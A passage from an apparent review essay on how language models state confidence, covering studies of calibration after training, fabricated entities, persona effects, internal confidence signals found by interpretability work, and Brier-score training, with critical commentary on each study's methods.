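| Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Judged answerable before (%) | Judged answerable after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 used in training | 68.0 | 96.6 | 81 | 68 |
| 1,000 others | 67.2 | 67.9 | 81 | 68 |

The model learned the answers to well over a thousand questions, but the share of them it said it could answer fell by 13 percentage points. The share fell by the same amount on questions whose answers it hadn't been taught, so the fall looks like a general side effect of the training, and the new knowledge apparently didn't affect the model's judgement of what it could answer. This is one run of one small model, but it is strong evidence that a model's knowledge can change without a matching change in its self-assessment.

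Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, a method that edits facts directly in a model's weights, to change 200 facts. Accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This drop means very little, because the model got only 7 of the 200 right before the edit, so the AUROC from before the edit is mostly noise. Comparing the average scores before and after the edit would be a better test.

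A model's self-assessment can also go out of date after training has improved it. Fu and colleagues trained the answerability judgement after one round of new facts and then froze it. Over two more rounds of new facts, the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it labelled answerable rose from 46% to 75%.

### Partial memories and memorized problems

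Researchers can also take knowledge away. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) weakened models in several ways, including using smaller versions, degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short and storing their weights less precisely. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, depending on how they had reached that accuracy. They were much more overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated than when they had no relevant knowledge or answered from supplied evidence.

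The models were less overconfident when they knew nothing than when remnants of a memory remained, so their confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy did. A model that always stated the same default confidence would instead be most overconfident where it knew least. This suggests that the models could recognize complete ignorance to some extent, and that remnants of a memory interfered with this ability.

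One possible reason is that a partial memory can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Fu and colleagues took 1,149 questions on which all 16 of a model's sampled answers were wrong and grouped them by how often the most common wrong answer appeared. The average answerability score was 41% when that answer made up at most a fifth of the samples, and 81% when it made up more than four fifths. Actual knowledge was close to zero in both groups, so the score was tracking something closer to what the model believes it knows. The relationship was weak overall, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the most consistent group had only 31 questions. The model may also have learned from training on correctness that consistent answers are usually right.

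Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that memorizing problems leads models to overrate their own reasoning. They had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident of solving. They altered each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the altered problems as infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

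Memorization is only one possible explanation for why models reject so many variations on their own problems. Changing every number by 15% can make a chemistry or medical problem inconsistent, and swapping its technical terms can make it meaningless. The researchers checked a tenth of the altered problems by hand while developing the method. The final prompt also offered "infeasible" as a reply, so some rejections may come from the change of prompt. The results also contain an error, because Claude's overall inconsistency score of 0.32 is supposed to be an average but is lower than its score in each of the four fields (0.36 to 0.48). Showing that the original confidence was inflated would require checking whether the models could solve the altered problems.

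### Invented people, papers and diseases

A question about something that doesn't exist is an extreme test, because there is nothing to know. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claim that models report their highest confidence when they are fabricating. They asked models from four families about common facts, true but odd facts (such as the cubic droppings of wombats), plausible inventions (such as a syndrome with a made-up name), obvious inventions, and things nobody could know. They describe confidence as moderate on the facts and highest on the plausible inventions. The AUROCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a right one.

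This is far below the AUROCs for stated confidence on ordinary questions, which are usually above 0.5. The mix of questions could explain the difference, since a model might rank its answers to real questions reasonably well and still be very confident about an invented syndrome. The scoring of refusals could also lower the AUROC, because a model that correctly declines to describe the syndrome and states 0% confidence might be scored as right with the lowest possible confidence. With 40 correct facts at 90%, 60 correct refusals at 0% and every fabrication at 80%, the AUROC would be 0.40, even though the model is more confident in facts than in fabrications.

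Fu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, before any extra training, on 3,369 questions from SelfAware, some of them unanswerable. The model labeled 90% of the questions it got wrong as ones it couldn't answer, with unanswerable questions counted as wrong, and its AUROC was 0.77. It also gave that label to 61% of the questions it would have got right, so the 90% partly reflects a general tendency to give that label. The test isn't quite the same, because the model assessed each question before answering it, and unanswerable questions aren't necessarily plausible inventions.

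Mason and Anand's own results on token probabilities suggest that the type of invention matters. In a larger experiment with 800 replies, they measured entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757 overall, but entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones. A model can easily write a reference like "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling a real paper. So small models may plausibly state high confidence in some kinds of fabrication, but the evidence doesn't establish that their confidence is generally highest when they fabricate.

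They also offer a proof that no model can be fully honest about such questions. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. If the study exists, honesty requires the model to give its conclusion with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If it doesn't exist, the model must decline with at least the same probability. The model's reply depends only on the question, which is the same in either case, so both conditions would have to hold at once. The two probabilities would then add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is below one half because the total would exceed 1.

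The proof is valid, but it assumes the model would be the same whether or not the study existed. If the study existed, the training text might mention it, which would change the model. The definition of honesty also doesn't allow an answer between yes and no. A model with no information about whether the study existed could give a 50% probability that it did, and would be well calibrated if half of such studies existed.

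Invented statements can also change a model's judgements about real facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open models a hundred statements to treat as true, then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. Some of the statements came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were newly invented, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The new inventions generally had a larger effect, and models often stopped accepting more than half of the facts they had previously called true. The models may not have become less sure where real cities are, because reading a hundred statements about nonexistent cities may lead a model to answer as if the whole exercise were about an imaginary world.

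### Rival answers that add up to more than 100%

When a model doesn't know an answer, it may give high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. Suppose we ask it, in separate conversations, how likely it is that an obscure actor was born in a particular year. It gives 60% for 1980, 40% for 1985 and 60% for 1990. These probabilities add up to 160%, but the total can't exceed 100% because the actor was born in only one year. Someone who trusted these probabilities would pay $0.60, $0.40 and $0.60 for three tickets that each pay $1 if their year is correct, spending $1.60 to get back at most $1.

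Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use "suggestibility" to describe how a model that knows little about a claim becomes more confident in it when the claim appears in the prompt. They point out that this isn't necessarily irrational, because each confidence score comes from a different prompt, and the fact that somebody has proposed an answer, such as 1980, might be weak evidence for it.

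To test this, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and measured P(True) separately for each answer. They then added up the values for each question, adjusting for answers that meant the same thing. If the model recognized its ignorance, the totals should be lower on questions it got wrong, because it would reject every candidate. If it firmly believed its mistakes, the totals should be similar for right and wrong answers. If it was suggestible, the totals should be higher on questions it got wrong.

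The results were mixed but favoured suggestibility. On some questions the model got wrong, the total was near 0, so the model sometimes recognized that none of the candidates was convincing. On others the total was very high, which made both the mean and the median higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The total was also above 1 for a substantial share of the questions the model got right, perhaps because some of those answers were educated guesses.

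The remedy is to divide the confidence in an answer, $c_0$, by the total for that answer and its rivals:

$$c_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\sum_i c_i\right)}$$

In the example, the three years get 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If the model had said 95%, 3% and 2%, nothing would change, because the total would already be 100%. The formula also leaves totals below 100% unchanged, since the right answer may not be on the list. It assumes that suggestion inflates all the rival answers by the same factor, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's full method averages the formula's result with the consistency of sampled answers. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered the ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA.

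High confidence in one answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes unless we also know its confidence in the alternatives. Even which answer a model favours can depend on how we ask. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate also received its highest P(True) on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in debates, where models reported confidence levels that couldn't all be justified together.

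### Playing an expert or a layman

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to play an expert in a subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In that role, each model answered multiple-choice science questions and separately estimated how many out of ten it could get right.

The score is the model's overconfidence in the role minus its ordinary overconfidence. Suppose a model normally predicts it will get 7 out of 10 answers right and gets 6, so it is overconfident by 1. Playing a layman, it predicts 3 and still gets 6, so it is underconfident by 3, and the score is −3 − 1 = −4. All three models had clearly positive scores as experts and negative ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

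So the estimates can't have followed actual knowledge alone. It's less clear that the models' self-assessment changed. A layman might well get 3 out of 10 on a hard physics test, so an estimate of 3 fits the character. The models still answer as well as they can, which is out of character. Xu and colleagues conclude that answering and estimating confidence are distinct processes, but the same pattern would appear if the models played the layman only when estimating.

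An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the model, in the same conversation, how many of its answers will match the answer key, regardless of what the character would think. If the estimate returned to normal, the persona had changed only the role the model was playing. If the estimate stayed low, and the model also passed on more questions when passing lost it points, a change in self-assessment would be more plausible. Asking about each question separately would also help, because a model that merely sounds more modest could lower every estimate by a similar amount without changing their order. A single estimate for ten questions can't show that pattern.

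Until someone runs such a test, role-play seems the simpler explanation, since the model was explicitly told to play a role. Zhang and colleagues praised and criticized models in their prompts without assigning a role, and the effects on stated confidence were much smaller.

Xu and colleagues also assigned the models a race, gender or age. Llama and Claude became underconfident in all of these roles, while GPT-4o changed little. Xu and colleagues report some of the differences between groups inconsistently. They describe the Asian persona as more confident than the others in their introduction, but list it in their conclusion among those that made most models underconfident. The general finding that such labels can shift confidence without much effect on accuracy is more reliable than the findings about particular groups.

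### Does giving an answer raise confidence?

Xu and colleagues use a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model sees ten questions and estimates its score without answering them, then answers them in a separate prompt. They compared this with two ordinary methods by giving GPT-4o 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 100 from the more obscure SimpleQA.

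| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) | Natural Questions: confidence (%) | SimpleQA: accuracy (%) | SimpleQA: confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each question and rate the answer | 74 | 77 | 31 | 87 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the score | 74 | 78 | 36 | 78 |
| Estimate the score on ten questions without answering | 74 | 75 | 36 | 25 |

The last two rows are the best comparison, because both use estimates for ten questions and the accuracy is the same. When GPT-4o answered first, its average estimate was 78% on both question sets. When it only looked at the questions, its estimate was 75% on the easier set and 25% on SimpleQA. Its estimates therefore reflected how much harder SimpleQA was for it only when it hadn't written answers first. The published ECE of 6 for the answer-free method on SimpleQA is a mistake, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between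 average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here, but the method still did far better than the others.

On the science questions, estimating confidence without answering gave a lower average ECE than rating each answer. It fell from 27 to 15 points for Llama, from 33 to 14 for Claude and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (These are averages of the results for each subject. The paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o seem to be swapped.) Much of the gain came from stating lower confidence, and on college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 4 to 17. An estimate made without answering may reflect only how hard the questions look.

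People seem to learn from doing a task in a way that models don't. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four language models predicted their performance at trivia, forecasts of football games and Oscar winners, and a drawing game like Pictionary. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand and had fairly similar success rates. When asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people adjusted their estimates.

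Part of the problem may be that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers placed each answer option from MMLU multiple-choice questions in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "very high".

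The answer was the same in both versions, and the model hadn't necessarily chosen it, since the researchers also inserted options it would have rejected. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases. As with personas, a model may be playing someone who has just given an answer and would normally defend it.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's because this improved calibration. But the test favours that result because it includes all four options for each question. Only 25% of the answers are correct, so almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE. AUROC would be a fairer measure.

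### What a user's reply changes

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared how four signals respond to a user's replies: stated confidence, the average token probability of the answer, P(True), and a probe. After the model's first answer, the user asked again, agreed, objected and proposed a wrong answer, or objected and proposed the right one. Tran trained the probe to predict correctness from the model's first answers, then kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation.

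The signals moved in different directions, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B. Its stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same or rose. Token probability often rose on the same turns, as the model repeated itself more fluently. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it tracked whether the model settled on an answer more than whether the answer was correct. P(True) barely moved when the user asked again or agreed, but it fell sharply when the user persuaded the model to accept a wrong answer.

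Tran argues that signals which respond to different events can't all measure a single underlying confidence. That is right if each signal is supposed to measure confidence alone, but the signals could share one estimate and also be affected by other things, such as the length of the conversation or how easy a phrase is to repeat. The evidence is also narrow. Tran measured P(True) only on 200 trivia questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the fall in stated confidence was mostly specific to that model, and the probe result didn't hold up on new questions for four of the other five models.

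The answers themselves were hard to change without new information. Tran picked out 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. Yet when Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it usually did so instead of repeating its answer, abstaining on 94% of these persistent errors and 62% of the questions it had got right twice.

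P(True) may also help distinguish a change of belief from a change of role. On the questions where Qwen2.5-7B dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) for its answer fell by an average of 0.85. P(True) should have stayed high if the model had come to believe the new answer, so the model seems to have gone along with the user while still rating that answer as probably false. Nobody seems to have tried this check on a model playing a layman. In that case, low stated confidence with an unchanged P(True) for the model's answers would suggest role-play.

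## Where inside the model does the stated number come from?

When a model plays a layman and states a low confidence number, it may have changed its assessment of its knowledge or only what it writes. The output alone can't show which of these happened, so some researchers trace the number back through the network to find where it forms.

A network has dozens of layers, and each layer updates the activations of every token, partly by copying in information from other tokens. This copying, called attention, uses only earlier tokens. Anything the model computes at tokens before the request for a rating therefore can't be a response to that request.

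### Before or after the request?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test two hypotheses. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that a model works out its confidence only when prompted for it. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model assesses an answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and looks it up later.

Most of their experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions listing ten confidence classes, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model had to name a class without reasoning. If the model stores its confidence, the signal should appear at the line break, and in earlier layers than at the final colon.

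The researchers first tried steering. They took the average difference in activations between the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated correct answers, and added it at one token and one layer at a time. This markedly raised or lowered the rating when added at the line break, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

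Next they tried patching, which damages the input and then restores one spot. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the rating dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. If a rating had fallen from 90% to 5%, that would bring it back to about 25%. Restoring the activations at the next token recovered nothing. They also tried noising, which leaves the answer intact and overwrites the activations at the line break with an average. This disrupted some ratings, so the model normally uses the information there.

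There is good evidence that the line break carries both the answer and the model's confidence in it, so the model isn't just storing the answer there to assess later. The researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. A confident answer got a lower rating when it received the activations from a doubtful one, and a doubtful answer got a higher rating when it received them from a confident one. These shifts were larger than those from swapping activations between two equally confident answers.

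Finally, they blocked attention, so that chosen tokens could no longer read from others:

| What the researchers blocked | Ratings that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10 |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10 |
| All later tokens reading the line break | 20 |
| All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50 |
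| The same, but the line break could still read it | 20 |
| All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70 |
| The same, but the line break could still read it | 40 |

Hiding the question and answer from the final colon changed no more ratings than the control did, so the model doesn't seem to go back and assess the answer when it writes its rating. With a much shorter prompt, hiding the line break from the colon changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. The confidence signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the rating through the line break.

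The table supports a weaker claim than the one Kumaran and colleagues make. They conclude that they have ruled out just-in-time computation and that stored confidence is the dominant route, though perhaps not the only one. But when no later token could attend to the line break, 80% of the ratings stayed the same, so much of the information must be able to travel another way. It might travel through the instructions, which contain over a hundred tokens and also come after the answer. The model could be assessing the answer as it processes them.

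The experiments also don't establish whether models assess their answers in ordinary use. They show that Gemma assesses an answer before anyone asks for a rating, but the prompt may be part of the reason. It opens by saying that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which suggests that some judgement is coming.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics problems and with a numeric scale. On MMLU, though, the swaps produced only a statistically insignificant trend. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the line break but noising had no effect there. Information about the rating built up over the written reasoning, so the model could probably get it from other positions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly reports that replacing activations at the digits of the stated confidence changed almost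 nothing, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning changed more.

### What the stored signal contains

A stored signal could just be a copy of the answer's token probability. To check, Kumaran and colleagues summarized each answer's token probabilities in six ways, including the average and the minimum. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than merely reporting how easily it produced the answer.

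At the last token before the answer, the model has read the question but has not yet answered. Activations there explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break in the same analysis. (The 38% comes from a separate analysis and may be too low because that analysis used different regression settings.) If the number reflected only how hard the question looks, most of the signal should have been present before the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used multiple-choice questions and found that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, but by then the model had also seen the options.

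Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse than its average token probability at separating right from wrong trivia answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). So the additional information in the stored signal needn't be about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* similarly found that the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't predict was related to abstention but not to correctness. Together, these results suggest that Gemma does assess its answer, though only moderately well, and that its stated confidence partly reports this assessment.

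That assessment may be separate from other signals that control what a model does. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Steering down along a confidence direction changed the stated number by more than 2 points on a 0-to-9 scale at almost every starting level. Steering along a direction that controls whether the model backtracks or commits to its current line of reasoning changed the number by less than 1 point. This doesn't contradict Kumaran's results on abstention, because deciding to backtrack is different from deciding whether to give a user a finished answer.

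### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, are much more skeptical of stated confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, mostly as base models. Each model attempted every problem 50 times. They trained one probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, and another to predict the number the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

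Each probe corresponds to a direction in the activations, and its reading is how far the activations extend along that direction. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Write $h$ for the activations, $v$ for the accuracy direction and $u$ for the confidence direction. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, then $v\cdot u=0$, and adding any amount $\alpha$ of $u$ leaves the accuracy reading unchanged:

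$$v\cdot(h+\alpha u)=v\cdot h+\alpha\,(v\cdot u)=v\cdot h$$

Because the two directions are perpendicular, the stated number can in principle change while the accuracy signal stays the same. But the two readings can still rise and fall together across questions, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. The right angle is also unsurprising, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

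Miao and Ungar tested how well the ten directions that best predicted accuracy could predict stated confidence. These directions explained at most 5.6% of its variation, and typically less than 3%. Compared with the angle, this result is better evidence that the models contained information about their chances of success, but that this information had little effect on the numbers they stated.

They also report a "reasoning contamination effect", in which the mismatch gets worse when the model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. For this comparison they used a simpler method to find each direction, subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it did both. A negative value means the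 activations associated with high stated confidence resemble those associated with low accuracy.

The effect may come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from the reasoning itself. The combined prompt asks for the number before the solution, and Miao and Ungar say they recorded all activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The result therefore doesn't show that working through a problem worsens a rating given afterwards. Fu and colleagues found that self-assessment instead improved as the model saw more of its own solution.

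### Correcting the number by steering

Miao and Ungar built their steering direction from high and low confidence ratings of the same question, which they got by instructing the model either to trust its reasoning or to assume that it was probably wrong. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong downward steering, and 99% with strong upward steering. Directions from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. However, the instructions don't change the model's ability to solve a question, so this method would tend to find a direction for sounding cautious or bold and leave out anything about accuracy.

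To correct the model's stated confidence, the researchers first use the accuracy probe to estimate its chance of solving a question. They then steer the model by the amount that should make it state that estimate. For example, if the probe's estimate is 40% and the model would normally state 80%, they steer it down until its average reply is about 40%. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

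These large improvements come from the probe, which learned from thousands of graded attempts. Steering only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, and a user with access to the activations could read the probe directly. Miao and Ungar describe poor calibration as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The results support this insofar as the model contains useful information, but they don't show that it could find that information without outside help.

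### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies describe stated confidence differently, in large part because they asked models different questions. Kumaran and colleagues, who describe it as sophisticated self-evaluation, showed a large instruction-tuned model an answer and asked whether it was right. Miao and Ungar, who describe it as largely detached from accuracy, asked smaller base models to predict whether they could solve a problem they hadn't tried. A model might be poor at such predictions and still be able to detect a wrong answer once it has one.

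The findings could also describe a single process, in which a model stores an assessment of its answer and bases its stated number on it, but much of the information about whether the answer is correct never reaches that assessment. Kumaran and colleagues saw signs of this too. Their probes could read correctness at several tokens where steering had no effect on the rating, so the information was present there but apparently unused.

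A direct test would find the accuracy direction at the line break in Gemma and steer along it. If the rating changed, the stored assessment would include at least some of the model's information about its accuracy. The existing steering experiment can't settle this because its direction was derived from 50 answers that were all correct. A similar experiment could address the layman problem. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test personas, but they suggest checking whether a persona changes the signal at the line break or only the final step of writing the number.

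### Familiar names

Some assessment happens before the model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models recognize people and things. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

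In all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question, while removing it from the network sharply reduced refusals. The feature seems to work partly by reducing later tokens' attention to the name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts about it.

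These features had much less effect on what the model reported about its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and measured its preference for "yes" over "no". It preferred "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the features shifted this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly. A familiarity signal can therefore affect whether a model answers a question but have little effect on whether it reports knowing the subject.

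*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". If the name is unknown, such as Michael Batkin, these features stay active and the model apologizes. When the researchers activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

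A model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that once recognition has switched off the default refusal, the model produces a plausible answer.

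If a user then asks for a confidence rating, the model may well give a high number, because the title is plausible given what it knows about Karpathy. This is a conjecture, since nobody measured stated confidence in this example. If correct, it would help explain why false sentences on the right topic raised the answerability score in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and why models are more overconfident when they have partial memories of a subject than when they know nothing about it.

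The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Signals other than familiarity are also available before a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted a Gemma model's mistakes on the questions it didn't decline. The best one separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

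### Circuits that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence in wrong answers. Two models with 3 billion parameters each answered factual questions, then gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers. They then traced the connections responsible for the difference.

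Cutting 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections removed 74 to 79% of its preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions. Only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for retrieving the answer, so the stated number seems to come mostly from different components.

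Replacing the model's answer lowered its confidence even when the replacement was wrong. In one example, the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", when he was a politician. When the researchers replaced answers like this with the right one, the model's preference for high numbers fell by an average of 8.5 points on their scale. It fell by 8.2 points with another wording of the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer such as "priest", and 8.7 with an irrelevant phrase such as "board game".

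A model that believes Feilden was an architect should doubt every other answer, including the right one, and this is roughly what happened. The result is consistent with a stated number that follows, at least crudely, what the model believes it knows. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit may impose a default of high confidence, but a pure default would not have changed with the answer. The researchers had selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence, so the result doesn't show that models generally ignore the truth. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components were the same as in the selected cases.

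Weakening the circuit greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, the Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.020, and its Brier score was 0.161. However, a model that is right 20% of the time would get almost the same scores by always stating 20%, so the improvement could come mainly from lowering every stated probability.

Stating confidence in words and in numbers may also depend on partly different mechanisms. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Depending on the answer format, the model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box, say that it doesn't know, or give a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was wrongly certain in 14% of these cases when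 it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score.

The researchers found that certainty was the model's default and that a small group of features had to override it to produce a word like "might". This is the reverse of Claude's default refusal, but the tasks are very different because Claude had to recall facts about people, whereas the puzzles contain all the information the model needs.

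Strengthening 20 of these uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words and 30 of the 82 errors where the model should have said it didn't know. It corrected only 1 of the 241 errors in scores, because the model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of 95%. The scores are a little ambiguous, since a model could be fully certain that the pencil's location is unknown, but the change that made the model say "might" almost never lowered its score.

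## Can training make the number follow knowledge?

Miao and Ungar corrected a model's stated confidence by steering it towards an outside probe's estimate. Training is meant to make the model state a better number without that help. This is hard because nobody can look up the right number to teach. An answer key shows that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model should have given it a 10% or a 60% chance of being right.

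In 2022, Lin and colleagues got around this by using GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions. They divided 21 kinds of arithmetic problem into sub-tasks, mainly by number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions from each. They used that accuracy as the target confidence for every answer in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 20% of one kind of subtraction right, the training data paired all its answers to such problems, right or wrong, with "20%".

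After training on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, GPT-3 stated its confidence in its answers to other kinds of problem. Some had several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems. Its stated confidence was too low, but its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always giving the one number that scored best on the training set. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant number (0.153) and worse than the answer's token probability (0.104).

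Because each target applied to a whole kind of problem, GPT-3 could do well in training by learning how hard each kind was for it, without assessing the particular answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. However, they found that simple cues, such as the size of the integers, couldn't explain the results. They also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as full training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the information it needed.

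### Why a squared penalty favours the true probability

Many later methods learn from individual right and wrong answers by using the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the penalty is smallest when $c=p$. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.36 for stating 95%, and 0.33 for stating 30%. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between the confidence and the outcome. It would average 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

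The probability the model learns to state also depends on which questions it can tell apart. Suppose it gets 90% of one kind of question right and 30% of another, in equal numbers. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it does best by stating 60% every time, for an average penalty of 0.24. If it can, stating 90% for the first kind and 30% for the second lowers the penalty to 0.15. Like the training for P(IK), this training therefore rewards the model for using anything that predicts success, including how hard a question looks.

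Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the penalty to the probabilities that a model assigns to each number it could state:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

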